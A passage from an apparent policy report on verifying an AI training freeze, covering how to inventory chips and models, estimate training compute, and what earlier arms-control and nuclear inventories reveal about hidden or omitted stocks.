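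### A trial that could measure it

Measurements could replace the estimates. A government could start by asking a few large companies for complete lists of their sites, including small and unpublicised ones. Without seeing the lists, a team of searchers would try to find the sites using satellite images, power records and sales data. Comparing their findings with the lists would show what share of the sites of each size they found, and how many other buildings they wrongly flagged for each real site. This test would be cheap, but it would measure only how well the team finds sites that nobody has hidden.

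A harder trial would include deliberate concealment. An independent team would have enough time and money to hide test clusters of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips well, and the searchers would not know how many clusters there were. Electric heaters could replace most of the chips in tests of images and power records, but tests of sales records and whistleblower programmes would need real purchases and employees.

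A small trial would leave some doubt even if the searchers found every site. If they found all 20 hidden sites of a given size, they could be 95% confident only that their detection rate was above 86%. They would have to find 59 out of 59 to be equally confident that it was above 95%. The chips for 59 sites of 1,000 H100s each would cost nearly $1.8 billion at about $30,000 per chip, so using the heaters instead would save a great deal of money.

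IFP's proposed competition would test for misuse of known clusters, so someone would have to organise a separate trial of searches for undeclared hardware. A domestic trial also can't reproduce a foreign government's control of the police, the grid and the sales records. The United States and China could test their searches under those conditions by each hiding a few harmless sites for the other to find, then revealing the locations at the end. Each side would learn its own detection rate and could keep its methods secret. That rate would overstate its ability to find a real project if the other government hid the project more carefully than the test sites.

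## Which existing models to list and how to establish their training compute

A trained model is harder to find than a chip because it is a file. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A copy fits on a few ordinary disks, and a link of 25 gigabits per second could send it abroad in under four minutes. The original stays in place, so nobody notices anything missing. An owner may also never release a model or mention it outside the company.

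Developers also make new models from existing ones. They fine-tune an old model, merge two, train a small one on a large one's answers, or round a model's parameters to save memory, so it is often unclear where one model ends and the next begins. The European Commission acknowledges this difficulty in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how it interprets the EU's AI Act. It treats everything a company does to a model after the start of its large pretraining run as part of the same model. Epoch AI likewise doesn't count the many variants of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B separately. A baseline could do the same, with one entry for each pretraining run and the later versions listed under it.

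### What an entry should record

Each entry would need the developer, the dates of the run, the training compute, any parent models, a fingerprint of every version, and the names of those who hold copies. Epoch AI's public database of models already has fields for much of this. DataHub's copy of that database has fields for the base model, the compute used for fine-tuning and for artificial training data, and upper and lower bounds on the total. The bounds are worth copying because a single figure doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. The database has no fields for fingerprints or holders of copies, which outsiders usually cannot find out.

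A fingerprint is typically 32 bytes long, whatever the size of the model, and it reveals nothing useful about the parameters, so owners could file fingerprints even for their most secret models. Nobody can build a new model that matches an old fingerprint, so inspectors could treat any model without a match as new.

A fingerprint identifies one exact file. If the owner rounds the parameters from 16 bits to 8, the fingerprint changes completely while the model behaves almost as before. Owners would have to file a fingerprint for every version they want to keep, and a dishonest owner might file thousands for saved copies of an unfinished run so it could choose among them later. The rules should therefore require a description of each file and let inspectors open a few at random.

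The list of holders will be the least reliable part, because a developer can name the cloud companies that host its model but not a thief who has copied it. For an open-weight model, the list is pointless, so the register should give the date and place of publication instead.

### Two ways to calculate training compute

One method works out how much arithmetic the training required:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

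A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training program works out how to adjust it. "Active" matters because DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), that means 37 billion of the 671 billion, and the developers trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

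6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An auditor who used all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high.

The other method starts from the hardware. DeepSeek reports 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Assuming the H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the most those chips could have done is:

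(2.788 × 10⁶ hours) × 3,600 seconds × (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) ≈ 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The two results agree if the chips ran at 33% of their peak. The comparison is fairer without the 124,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek spent on post-training and on teaching the model to handle longer texts, because the 14.8 trillion tokens cover pretraining only. The remaining 2.664 million chip-hours give a maximum of 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, so the chips would have run at 35% of their peak, which is believable for a large run.

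Utilisation is the weak point of the hardware method. The Commission's worked examples assume 50%, which would put V3's pretraining at 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimate from the token count is 31% lower, so the assumption by itself would put the hardware estimate just outside the 30% error the Commission allows.

### What an auditor learns from a mismatch

If DeepSeek reported V3's true pretraining hours but only 5 trillion training tokens, the computation required would fall to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 12% of what the chips could have done in that time. At normal efficiency, about two-thirds of the chip time would be unexplained.

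A gap like that may have an innocent cause, such as a slow network or a fault that forced the developers to go back to an earlier saved copy and repeat weeks of work. DeepSeek says it never had to go back during V3's training, so it couldn't give that second explanation. Less innocently, the developers could have trained the model on far more data than they declared, or also used the chips to train something else.

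In the second declaration, the token count is correct but the chip time is reduced to 900,000 hours. In that time, the chips could have performed at most 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, slightly less than the training required. But DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the peak is twice as high and the implied utilisation is only 51%, which would be very efficient but possible. An auditor should therefore ask which number format was used before concluding that the declaration is false.

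Agreement between a developer's reported training tokens and chip-hours is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a developer that halves both figures still appears to have used 35% of its chips' peak performance. At least one of the figures therefore has to come from a source outside the developer, such as a cloud provider's bills or a site's electricity records. Anyone can also count an open-weight model's parameters in the published files, but they still have to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens.

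### What belongs in the total

The formula with the factor of 6 suits a single run of text prediction, but much of modern training works differently. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Writing the answers can take more computing than learning from them. Developers also use models to write synthetic training data, then discard most of it.

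The Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and it counts the compute used to generate all 100. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and the developer generates ten tokens for each one it keeps. If the same model generates the samples and trains on them, each token kept therefore requires about 20 operations per parameter for generation and six for training. The simple formula would include only the six, less than a quarter of the total.

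The Commission generally counts all computing that contributes to a model's abilities when it decides whether the model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its guidelines aren't binding, but it will base its enforcement on them.

| Computing used for | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters went into this one | Yes |
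| Synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training the stronger model in distillation | No |
| Training reward models, which score answers | No |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

These rules give a regulator a workable but rough first filter, and a baseline needs more. DeepSeek-V3 shows the problem with distillation, because its developers used a model from their R1 series to teach it to reason. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the European rules, none of that would count towards V3's total, although the compute used to produce private training samples would. The entry for V3 should therefore name R1 as a parent, even though R1's FLOP are left out of the total.

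The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. The exclusion would apparently also let a company close to the limit lower its total by publishing the data it had generated.

Merging two unrelated models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train produces a model with a combined total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the European threshold of 10²⁵ although neither parent does. If both parents are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, simple addition counts the base model's compute twice. Recording each model's parents in the register makes it possible to avoid this.

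Developers report the total to two significant figures and describe how they estimated it. The permitted error of 30% matters most near a limit. For example, a model declared at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have taken 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### When a modified model becomes a new one

If another company modifies a model, the Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model when the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, that threshold would be 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold is relative because training a large model on a given amount of text takes more compute than training a small one on the same text. The Commission concedes that few modifications are currently this large.

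If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit is fixed at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for models that the law treats as posing systemic risk, normally those above 10²⁵ FLOP, and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for the rest. V3 is below 10²⁵ FLOP, so without DeepSeek's published numbers the limit for modifying it would be about 33 times lower.

The rule decides who has to do the paperwork in Europe. It would make a poor definition of a new model under a freeze, which needs a running total of training compute for each family of models. The rule applies only to outsiders, so a company could keep training its own model for years and still have the same model, however much computing it added, though it would have to notify the Commission once the total passed 10²⁵. Even among outsiders, if five companies in succession each added 30% to the version they received, the total would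 grow 3.7-fold without any of them exceeding the rule's threshold.

### How many models there are

| Training compute above | Known models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | More than 40 released in 2023 alone; no current total | Epoch AI |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 50 to 100 by mid-2025 | MIRI's draft |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 33 by mid-2025, and 22 more that might be | Epoch AI |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 by mid-2025, and Grok 4 | Epoch AI and its later summary |

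The lower end of MIRI's range is probably too low. Epoch AI's 33 models are all above 10²⁴ FLOP, and most of the 22 doubtful ones almost certainly are too, which makes about 50, not counting models like V3. V3 cost $5.6 million to train at DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, so a model of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $1.7 million. A register with MIRI's ceiling would have to include many developers that are not usually considered frontier companies.

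The list is short, but most of its compute figures are imprecise. Epoch AI grades nine of the 33 models as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative, and it gives no number for eight of the speculative ones. Of the two models above 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 has a high-precision estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 has a speculative one of 1.5 × 10²⁶. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the researchers derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ from little more than a remark that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars".

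Where developers publish nothing useful, Epoch AI often estimates training compute from test scores. It takes models with known training compute, fits a curve relating compute to the score on each test, and uses the curves to find the compute that would explain the new model's scores. To check the method, the researchers hid the known figures one at a time and tried to recover them. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They estimated 4.6 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V2, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. For Qwen-2.5 72B they estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which is below it. They don't use the method for reasoning models, because those models' scores depend on inference compute as well as training compute.

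There is hardly any public information about the closed models of 2026. The list of 33 ends in mid-2025. Epoch AI's summary of its findings, which links to data from July 2026, still names Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The summary also estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. If that growth had continued, the largest run of mid-2026 would have taken around 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Fithian's guess about the chips behind GPT-6 Astra implies only 4 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the H100's speed. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer, so the owners of the most capable models would have to provide the baseline figures for them.

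### Exempting old models, capping their training or restricting their use

The simplest choice is to exempt every model that existed on the opening date. Customers keep their services, and nobody has to decide which models are too dangerous. But if the exemption also covers further training, the owners of the best models can keep improving them without limit while the freeze restrains only their competitors.

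MIRI's draft therefore lets people keep their old models but treats any further training of them as post-training, with a cap of 10²³ FLOP. That cap would have allowed 16 times as much post-training as DeepSeek did on V3, which took 5,000 chip-hours, or about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP at 35% utilisation. But developers have put far more computing into reinforcement learning since V3 came out in 2024, so the cap would restrict current practice more.

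An absolute cap also restricts large models more than small ones. With 10²³ FLOP, a developer could train V3 on another 450 billion tokens, but could train a model with ten times as many active parameters on only 45 billion. The Commission chose a relative limit to avoid this effect. In a freeze, the effect is an advantage, because the drafters fear the largest models most.

Read literally, the draft applies its cap to each run, so a developer could do ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP one after another. Every run above 10²² FLOP needs inspectors' approval, so they could stop this, but only if they keep a running total.

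The strictest option is to restrict the use of existing models, for instance by allowing only approved ones to run. This is feasible for closed models, which a few companies run from large data centres, but it largely fails for models with open weights. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 fits in the memory of nine H100s, and MIRI's plan leaves clusters of up to 16 of these chips unregistered. MIRI accepts that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public, and aims only to prevent large modifications to them.

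Governments may also hold the least paperwork on open-weight models. The European rules exempt free and open-source models from the duty to keep technical documentation unless they belong to the systemic-risk class. A developer could therefore legally put a model of V3's size on the market under a free and open-source licence without having to file a FLOP figure anywhere.

A mixed policy seems the most practical. It would list every model family above the ceiling in the register and cap further training for all of them, but restrict use only for closed models that had done badly in safety tests.

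### Unfinished runs and unreleased models

The EU has already tried something like an opening list of unfinished runs. The AI Act's duties for models above 10²⁵ FLOP began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission expected any company training such a model for the European market, or planning to, to notify it within two weeks. The Commission has companies estimate a run's total compute before it starts, which they can do because they reserve the chips in advance. It couldn't fine companies for missing the deadline until a year later.

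A baseline entry for an unfinished run would add the FLOP used so far and a fingerprint of the latest saved copy. MIRI's draft would stop any run above its limits until inspectors approved it, but its definitions don't settle whether the owner of a smaller run may continue. Suppose a run has used 3 × 10²³ of a planned 8 × 10²³ FLOP by the opening day. As a new run, it is under the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and could continue with approval. But the draft also counts any training of an AI "created before" the agreement as post-training, and it isn't clear whether that includes a half-trained model. If it does, the remaining 5 × 10²³ FLOP is five times the post-training cap of 10²³.

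A general right to finish runs already under way would be worse, because companies would start as many large runs as they could the day before the deadline. Setting the cut-off at the date negotiators first announce the freeze would reduce this incentive, though companies that expect an announcement could still start early.

Unreleased models are harder to list because they may leave no trace outside the company. Epoch AI looks for large models among new releases, at the top of test rankings and among popular downloads, so its search misses models that stay inside a company. The European rules can also miss a model that stays in the laboratory, but a model used internally counts as being on the market if the company relies on it to provide a service to others, or if its use affects people's rights in the EU.

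Records of chip use are the best way to check that the list of models is complete. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining occupied 2,048 chips for 54 days, and inspectors should be able to match any block of use that large to a listed model, a failed run or some other declared job. This works only if the logs survive and inspectors know about the site. A company could also claim that a run failed and that it deleted the resulting model. Inspectors can verify that a particular disk is blank, but they can't rule out copies elsewhere.

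### Proving how a model was trained

The strongest evidence would come from rerunning randomly chosen parts of the training, as Baker and colleagues suggest for declared work in general. In a version close to Shavit's 2023 scheme, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals during the run, records which data it used and in what order, and files fingerprints of the copies and records with an inspector. The inspector later reruns a few intervals, starting each from the copy saved at its beginning, and compares the result with the next saved copy.

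This would be affordable for a run like V3's, whose 54 days contain about 1,300 one-hour intervals. If a tenth of them were false, checking 30 would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The repeats would take about 61,000 chip-hours, or 2.3% of the original run, and cost roughly $123,000. Storage would be a bigger problem, because hourly copies of 671 gigabytes come to almost 900 terabytes, and the extra data needed to resume training would multiply that several times.

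The first interval needs a separate check, because a developer could hide most of the computing by beginning its official record with a model it had already trained in secret. An inspector should see random parameters at the start and a model that predicts text very badly for the first few hours.

Two problems make this method hard to use soon. Chips round numbers and add them in slightly different orders, so an honest repeat won't match the saved copy exactly, and a cheat could hide small changes within the difference the inspector allows. The inspector also needs the developer's secret code and data, and the jointly trusted computers that Baker and colleagues propose for handling them aren't ready for use between rival states. A cryptographic proof could in principle show that the training took place as described without revealing the code or data, but producing one takes far more computing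 than the training itself, which rules it out for a run of this size.

The method also depends on records that developers made at the time. MIRI's draft would secure these for future runs by requiring developers to submit their code, data and an estimate of the FLOP before starting, and to hand over saved copies on request. But the models on an opening inventory were trained before any such duty existed. The Commission accepts that providers of older models may no longer have some information about their training data, and asks them to disclose and justify the gaps.

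For those models, an inspector would have to settle for a range. Test scores give a rough estimate that requires no cooperation beyond access to the model, though distillation and reasoning distort it. The hardware sets an upper limit. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 could have performed at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a full year at 40% of their 16-bit peak. If the company had no other chips, that would rule out a secret model of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not one trained with eight times V3's compute.

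## What the opening inventories of earlier arms-control treaties showed

Governments have drawn up opening inventories of missiles, tanks, nuclear material and chemical weapons. Inspectors usually confirmed the declared items within a few months. They took longer to discover what a state had omitted, and sometimes learned of it only because someone else revealed it.

### Weapons that inspectors could count

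Three treaties from the end of the Cold War are the closest precedents for counting chips.

| Treaty | What states listed | Period for the first inspections | What inspectors visited | Main gap or dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, their launchers and equipment | 60 days | 129 of 130 Soviet sites; 31 inspections of American sites | 72 unlisted missiles in Eastern Europe |
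| START I (1991) | Long-range missiles, heavy bombers and their bases | 120 days | 73 inspections in the former Soviet Union, 36 in the United States | One inspection postponed because of the fighting in Chechnya |
| CFE Treaty (1990) | Tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters in Europe | 120 days | A sample, set at 20% of each state's declared units and depots | About 5,500 Soviet items left out; site boundaries redrawn |

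The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of missiles. When it took effect on 1 June 1988, they exchanged lists of the items at each site, with photographs, measurements, site diagrams and map coordinates. According to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet list had 5,439 items at 130 sites and the American one had 2,332 at 31.

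Inspections began 30 days later. A team named its destination only after landing, and the hosts then had nine hours to get it there. Inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container big enough to hold a listed item. The only Soviet site without a baseline inspection was the missile factory at Votkinsk, where American monitors took up permanent posts outside. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides recorded 7,681 items, 90 fewer than they had declared. The Soviet Union had begun destroying missiles in July, which may explain some of the difference.

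This was fast work for a new organisation. Willford's *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (1997) records that the American agency started in February 1988 with 40 people and rehearsed in the United States and Europe before the treaty took effect. By the summer it had about 120 people, with fewer than 15 at headquarters at times, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Critical Logistical Infrastructure*. At the same pace, inspectors would need five to 20 months to visit the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts.

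The INF declarations contained mistakes. The Soviet Union corrected errors in its data in the summer of 1988, and two SS-12 missiles were found at a base from which they should have been removed. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, a critique of the US government's review, attributes most of the confirmed violations to sloppiness and disagreements about procedure.

The SS-23 missiles were a more serious matter. Moscow had declared 239 of them. The United States learned that the Soviet Union had also supplied 72 to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria only after East Germany announced in early 1990 that it was destroying some of its own. The transfers had taken place two years before the treaty was signed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that some American officials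 thought the missiles had simply got lost. The US government later concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith.

It is debatable whether the Soviet list was incomplete, because the treaty required each party to eliminate "its" missiles, and the unlisted missiles arguably belonged to countries that had not signed. Hafemeister adds that American negotiators had not asked about such arrangements, partly because they didn't want to discuss the Pershing missiles that West Germany owned. An AI agreement could have the same loophole for chips in non-member countries. To close it, each member state should declare the chips it sent abroad in the years before the baseline date, as well as those it still holds.

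The 72 missiles were almost 4% of the Soviet-made missiles in the treaty's categories, and the US government still judged that the treaty had strengthened Western security. The same percentage of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be about 750,000, enough to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about 39 days at 40% utilization. A level of completeness that was good enough for missiles would therefore be too low to enforce most of the proposed ceilings on training.

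START I, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, used the same method. According to Carey (1995), the director of the American inspection agency told reporters that the first inspections would "verify the accurateness and completeness" of the data. Inspectors could verify completeness only at the sites they inspected, where the treaty's inspection rules, in the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol*, let them confirm that there were no covered items beyond those declared. They had to leave most of the search for secret sites to satellites and spies.

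### Moving equipment and redrawing boundaries

A state that has time to prepare for an inventory may declare less than other states expect, as the Soviet Union did under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). The 22 signatories exchanged their data on 18 November 1990, the day before they signed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union declared 20,000 to 40,000 fewer items of equipment than American officials expected.

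Soviet diplomats said that the army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks since 1989 and moved another 8,000 to Asia or to depots beyond the Ural Mountains, where the treaty did not apply. The Federation of American Scientists' *Over my dead body!* reports that documents later supported this account. The declaration was largely correct about what remained in Europe, but thousands of usable tanks had left before the count. Chip owners could likewise move chips outside the area covered by a freeze in the months between its announcement and its baseline date.

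A second dispute took longer to settle. The Soviet Union had reassigned three army divisions to the naval infantry, given more equipment to a new coastal defence force, and classed 1,791 armoured vehicles of its missile forces as internal security equipment. It claimed that none of this equipment counted under the treaty. The disputed equipment came to about 5,500 items, or 7% of the Soviet equipment in the area. The American president refused to send the treaty to the Senate while the dispute lasted, and the United States ratified it only in December 1991.

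These tanks stayed in Europe under a different label, and nobody had hidden them. A government might similarly transfer a computing cluster to its defence ministry and claim an exemption. A baseline that exempts military or security users would encourage such transfers, so the rules should cover every chip of a given type, whoever holds it.

When inspections began in July 1992, NATO countries planned 251 visits in 120 days. Each state had to accept a number of inspections equal to 20% of its "objects of verification", mostly regiments, air units and depots. If a state had misreported ten of these and inspectors chose a fifth of the total at random, they would have an 89% chance of visiting at least one of the ten. If the state had misreported just one, the chance of visiting it would be 20%.

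Russia then narrowed what counted as a site. Under the agreed definition, inspectors could see a whole installation except areas that served only another unit. Russia's new diagrams showed a separate boundary around each unit and left out the shared areas. The Federation of American Scientists' *Declared Site Access* describes a dormitory whose left side belonged to one site and whose right side belonged to another. Inspectors also had to name the exact unit when they arrived in the country, which gave the hosts six to nine hours, instead of about one, to move equipment across the road.

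American teams brought maps based on overhead images and recorded eight formal objections. Russia corrected its diagrams that December, but Belarus and Ukraine did not correct theirs. The same trick would be possible at a data-centre campus with several halls and several tenants. The agreement should define a site by its outer fence and let inspectors choose the hall after they arrive.

### Why the first figure is the hardest to check for nuclear material

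Uranium and plutonium are harder to count than tanks, because they come as powders, liquids and metal, and someone can take a little from many containers. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each sends the agency an initial report of its nuclear material. After that, inspectors check a balance for each part of a plant:

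material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 250. It should have 550 left. If inspectors measure 546, 4 kilograms are missing, but a 1% measurement error could explain that. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as the amount needed for one weapon. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that critics consider the agency's figures too high by a factor of two to eight.

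Chips are easier in this respect because inspectors can count 11,200 chips exactly. Training compute is more like plutonium because inspectors have to estimate it, and the European Commission permits an error of 30%, which is far worse than 1%.

The balance can't reveal an omission from the opening stock. If a state made 10 kilograms of material before its first report and left them out, every later balance will still add up. Inspectors can find the omission only by working out how much the state must have produced in the past. The same applies to a chip bought or a model trained before the baseline date and left out of the first report.

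### North Korea, South Africa and Iraq

North Korea sent its initial report in May 1992. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it claimed to have separated from damaged fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and sent the samples to laboratories.

The analysis relied on the radioactive decay of plutonium-241, which turns into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount present indicates how long ago the plutonium was last purified. If 5% of the plutonium-241 has decayed, the purification took place about a year earlier, and if 14% has, about three years earlier. The North Korean samples had several different ages, so plutonium had been separated more than once. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that was supposed to have come from it.

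The samples proved within a year that North Korea had lied in its declaration, but they did not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. In February 1993 the IAEA, relying partly on American satellite photographs, asked to visit two sites where it suspected North Korea was holding undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inventory had led to a crisis that the inspectors had no power to resolve.

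South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, after secretly building and dismantling six nuclear weapons. Its initial report listed the highly enriched uranium recovered from them, but the government did not reveal the weapons programme until March 1993. Inspectors had to establish whether the enrichment plant, which had run for more than a decade, could have produced more of this uranium than South Africa had declared.

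Inspectors used the enrichment plant's operating records. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the part that a weapon needs, and enrichment concentrates it without creating any. All the uranium-235 that entered the plant must therefore be in the product, in the waste or stuck in the equipment. Inspectors compared the records with measurements of what remained and questioned former staff. They found no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete. The government wanted its declaration to be believed, but the work still took about two years and left some uncertainty about the waste.

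In Iraq, by contrast, the IAEA regularly inspected declared material before the 1991 Gulf War and found it in order, while Iraq worked on enrichment in undeclared buildings, some of them at the research centre that inspectors visited. Inspectors uncovered the programme after the war, when the UN Security Council gave them far wider powers. Baker explains that the original agreements were meant to check known facilities, not to find secret ones.

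Governments then negotiated the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access. States that join must report related sites without nuclear material, such as factories that make centrifuges. With some qualifications, inspectors may visit any location in the country and take samples, usually with 24 hours' notice. Joining is voluntary, and many states have not done so. Even with these powers, the agency depends mainly on national intelligence services to tell it where to look.

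### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had taken the last of them out of the country by June 2014. Inspectors succeeded in checking the correctness of what Syria had declared, despite the civil war.

Syria's declaration was incomplete. Inspectors found traces of nerve agents it hadn't declared, and the government repeatedly amended its list when they confronted it with the evidence. International investigators held the government responsible for a sarin attack in April 2017, almost three years after the declared stock was gone. The Assad government fell in December 2024, and in 2025 the inspectors' organisation put the number of suspected sites at more than 100, compared with the 27 that the old government had declared.

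### Traces, records, access and cooperation

Physical traces gave inspectors their best evidence against uncooperative governments in North Korea and Syria. AI chips leave no comparable traces. A chip that helped train a forbidden model looks the same as one that served customers, and an empty data hall shows at most that its owner once had a lot of power and cooling. Deleted model weights leave even less evidence, since a wiped disk gives no sign that it once held a copy.

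Production records are a more promising parallel. South Africa's plant logs let inspectors compare what went into the plant with what came out, and chipmakers' sales records could serve the same purpose for hardware. They would have an advantage over the South African logs because the seller keeps them, not the state under inspection. For a model, the nearest equivalent is the owner's log of chip use. Because owners could destroy these logs, a ban on doing so would have to take effect well before the baseline date.

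Records of ordinary purchases can also expose a false explanation. Baker cites the IAEA's investigation of a suspected secret reactor in Syria, which was unrelated to the country's chemical weapons. Syria had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding, and claimed it was for hospital treatment rooms. The shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the suspected reactor building was destroyed. A state hiding a data centre would have to invent similar explanations for buying transformers and cooling equipment.

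Inspectors need access to sites because traces and records can only show them where to look. Site visits would work nearly as well for chips as for missiles, but badly for model weights, because inspectors can't establish what is on every disk in a building, particularly if the files are encrypted. A refusal of access is at least informative. The IAEA can report a state to the Security Council because it is unable to verify compliance, without proving that nuclear material was diverted. Inspectors would be in a weaker position under MIRI's draft, which would let the United States or China veto an inspection.

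How willing the state was to disclose probably mattered most. South Africa had given up its weapons and gained from being believed, while Iraq wanted to keep its programme. A freeze might put the United States and China somewhere in between, because each would want proof from the other while keeping the option to resume training. Negotiators can make accurate declarations more likely by letting states correct their first ones without penalty for a few months, as the Soviet Union was in effect allowed to do in 1988.

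### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Mauricio Baker, who later led the survey of six verification layers, made the most detailed case for the comparison in 2023. He considered how mechanisms on specialised chips could verify rules on training with large numbers of them, which is a narrower problem than a full baseline. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear arms control had managed.

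Baker's evidence is the record of the strongest verification systems for missile limits, nuclear material and test bans. None had a known major failure, but there were at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. The weaker system that preceded the Additional Protocol repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, though governments discovered or abandoned all those weapons programmes before they produced a weapon. The cost of verification need not be prohibitive. The IAEA spent about $150 million on it in 2022, and Baker's rough estimate of the direct cost of inspecting data centres is similar or lower.

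The clean record is encouraging but weaker than it sounds, especially as evidence about completeness. Known failures don't include violations that a system missed, and the verdict on the INF Treaty depends on not counting the 72 missiles in Eastern Europe as a major failure.

The speed of a possible violation is a bigger problem. The IAEA inspects nuclear material every one, three or 12 months, depending on how long a state would need to turn it into a weapon. A similar timetable would be reasonable for a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, because a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would need most of a year to reach it. The same cluster could reach 10²⁴ FLOP within hours, so inspections months apart would be too infrequent for a limit that low.

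Baker concedes that states probably won't accept verification as costly for AI as for nuclear weapons, because they give AI security a lower priority. He thinks this could change, as priorities did after the Cuban Missile Crisis and again after Iraq. His conclusion also depends on methods that can check chips without exposing secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues later found that states could not yet verify limits on training, which suggests that those methods were still missing in 2025.

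He therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system that has the legal powers to expand quickly. Every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one, and the later inventories took less work. The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia concluded in 2010, needed no baseline inspections because the Americans already had data from 15 years of inspections under START I, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010).

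## How the inventory would be kept current

The Americans could reuse their START I data because a missile force changes slowly. The stock of AI chips changes much faster. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* estimates that it grows 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7- to 4.1-fold. At 3.3-fold a year, the stock would rise by 34% in 90 days and by 48% in the 120 days that MIRI's draft treaty allows for the first register. The interval gives a 120-day rise of 39% to 59%. If the whole stock grew at Epoch AI's newer rate of 2.5-fold a year, it would rise by 35% in 120 days. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI cautions that the signs aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

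Suppose the world has 50 million H100-equivalents on the opening day, slightly fewer than the earlier projections for the end of 2026. Even at the slower rate, suppliers would deliver nearly 18 million more before the first register was due. That is more than Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate of the world stock. Entries for single sites also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 grew from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025.

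Newly delivered chips are less worrying than old chips that the count missed, because sellers have fresh records of where the new ones went. Officials don't have to repeat the whole count if they keep a running balance, as nuclear inspectors do for plutonium. But small gaps in the delivery records add up. If officials recorded 98% of the 18 million chips delivered over four months, they would lose track of about 350,000. That is more than half the number smugglers are thought to have brought into China by the end of 2025.

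### Cut-off dates and the rush before them

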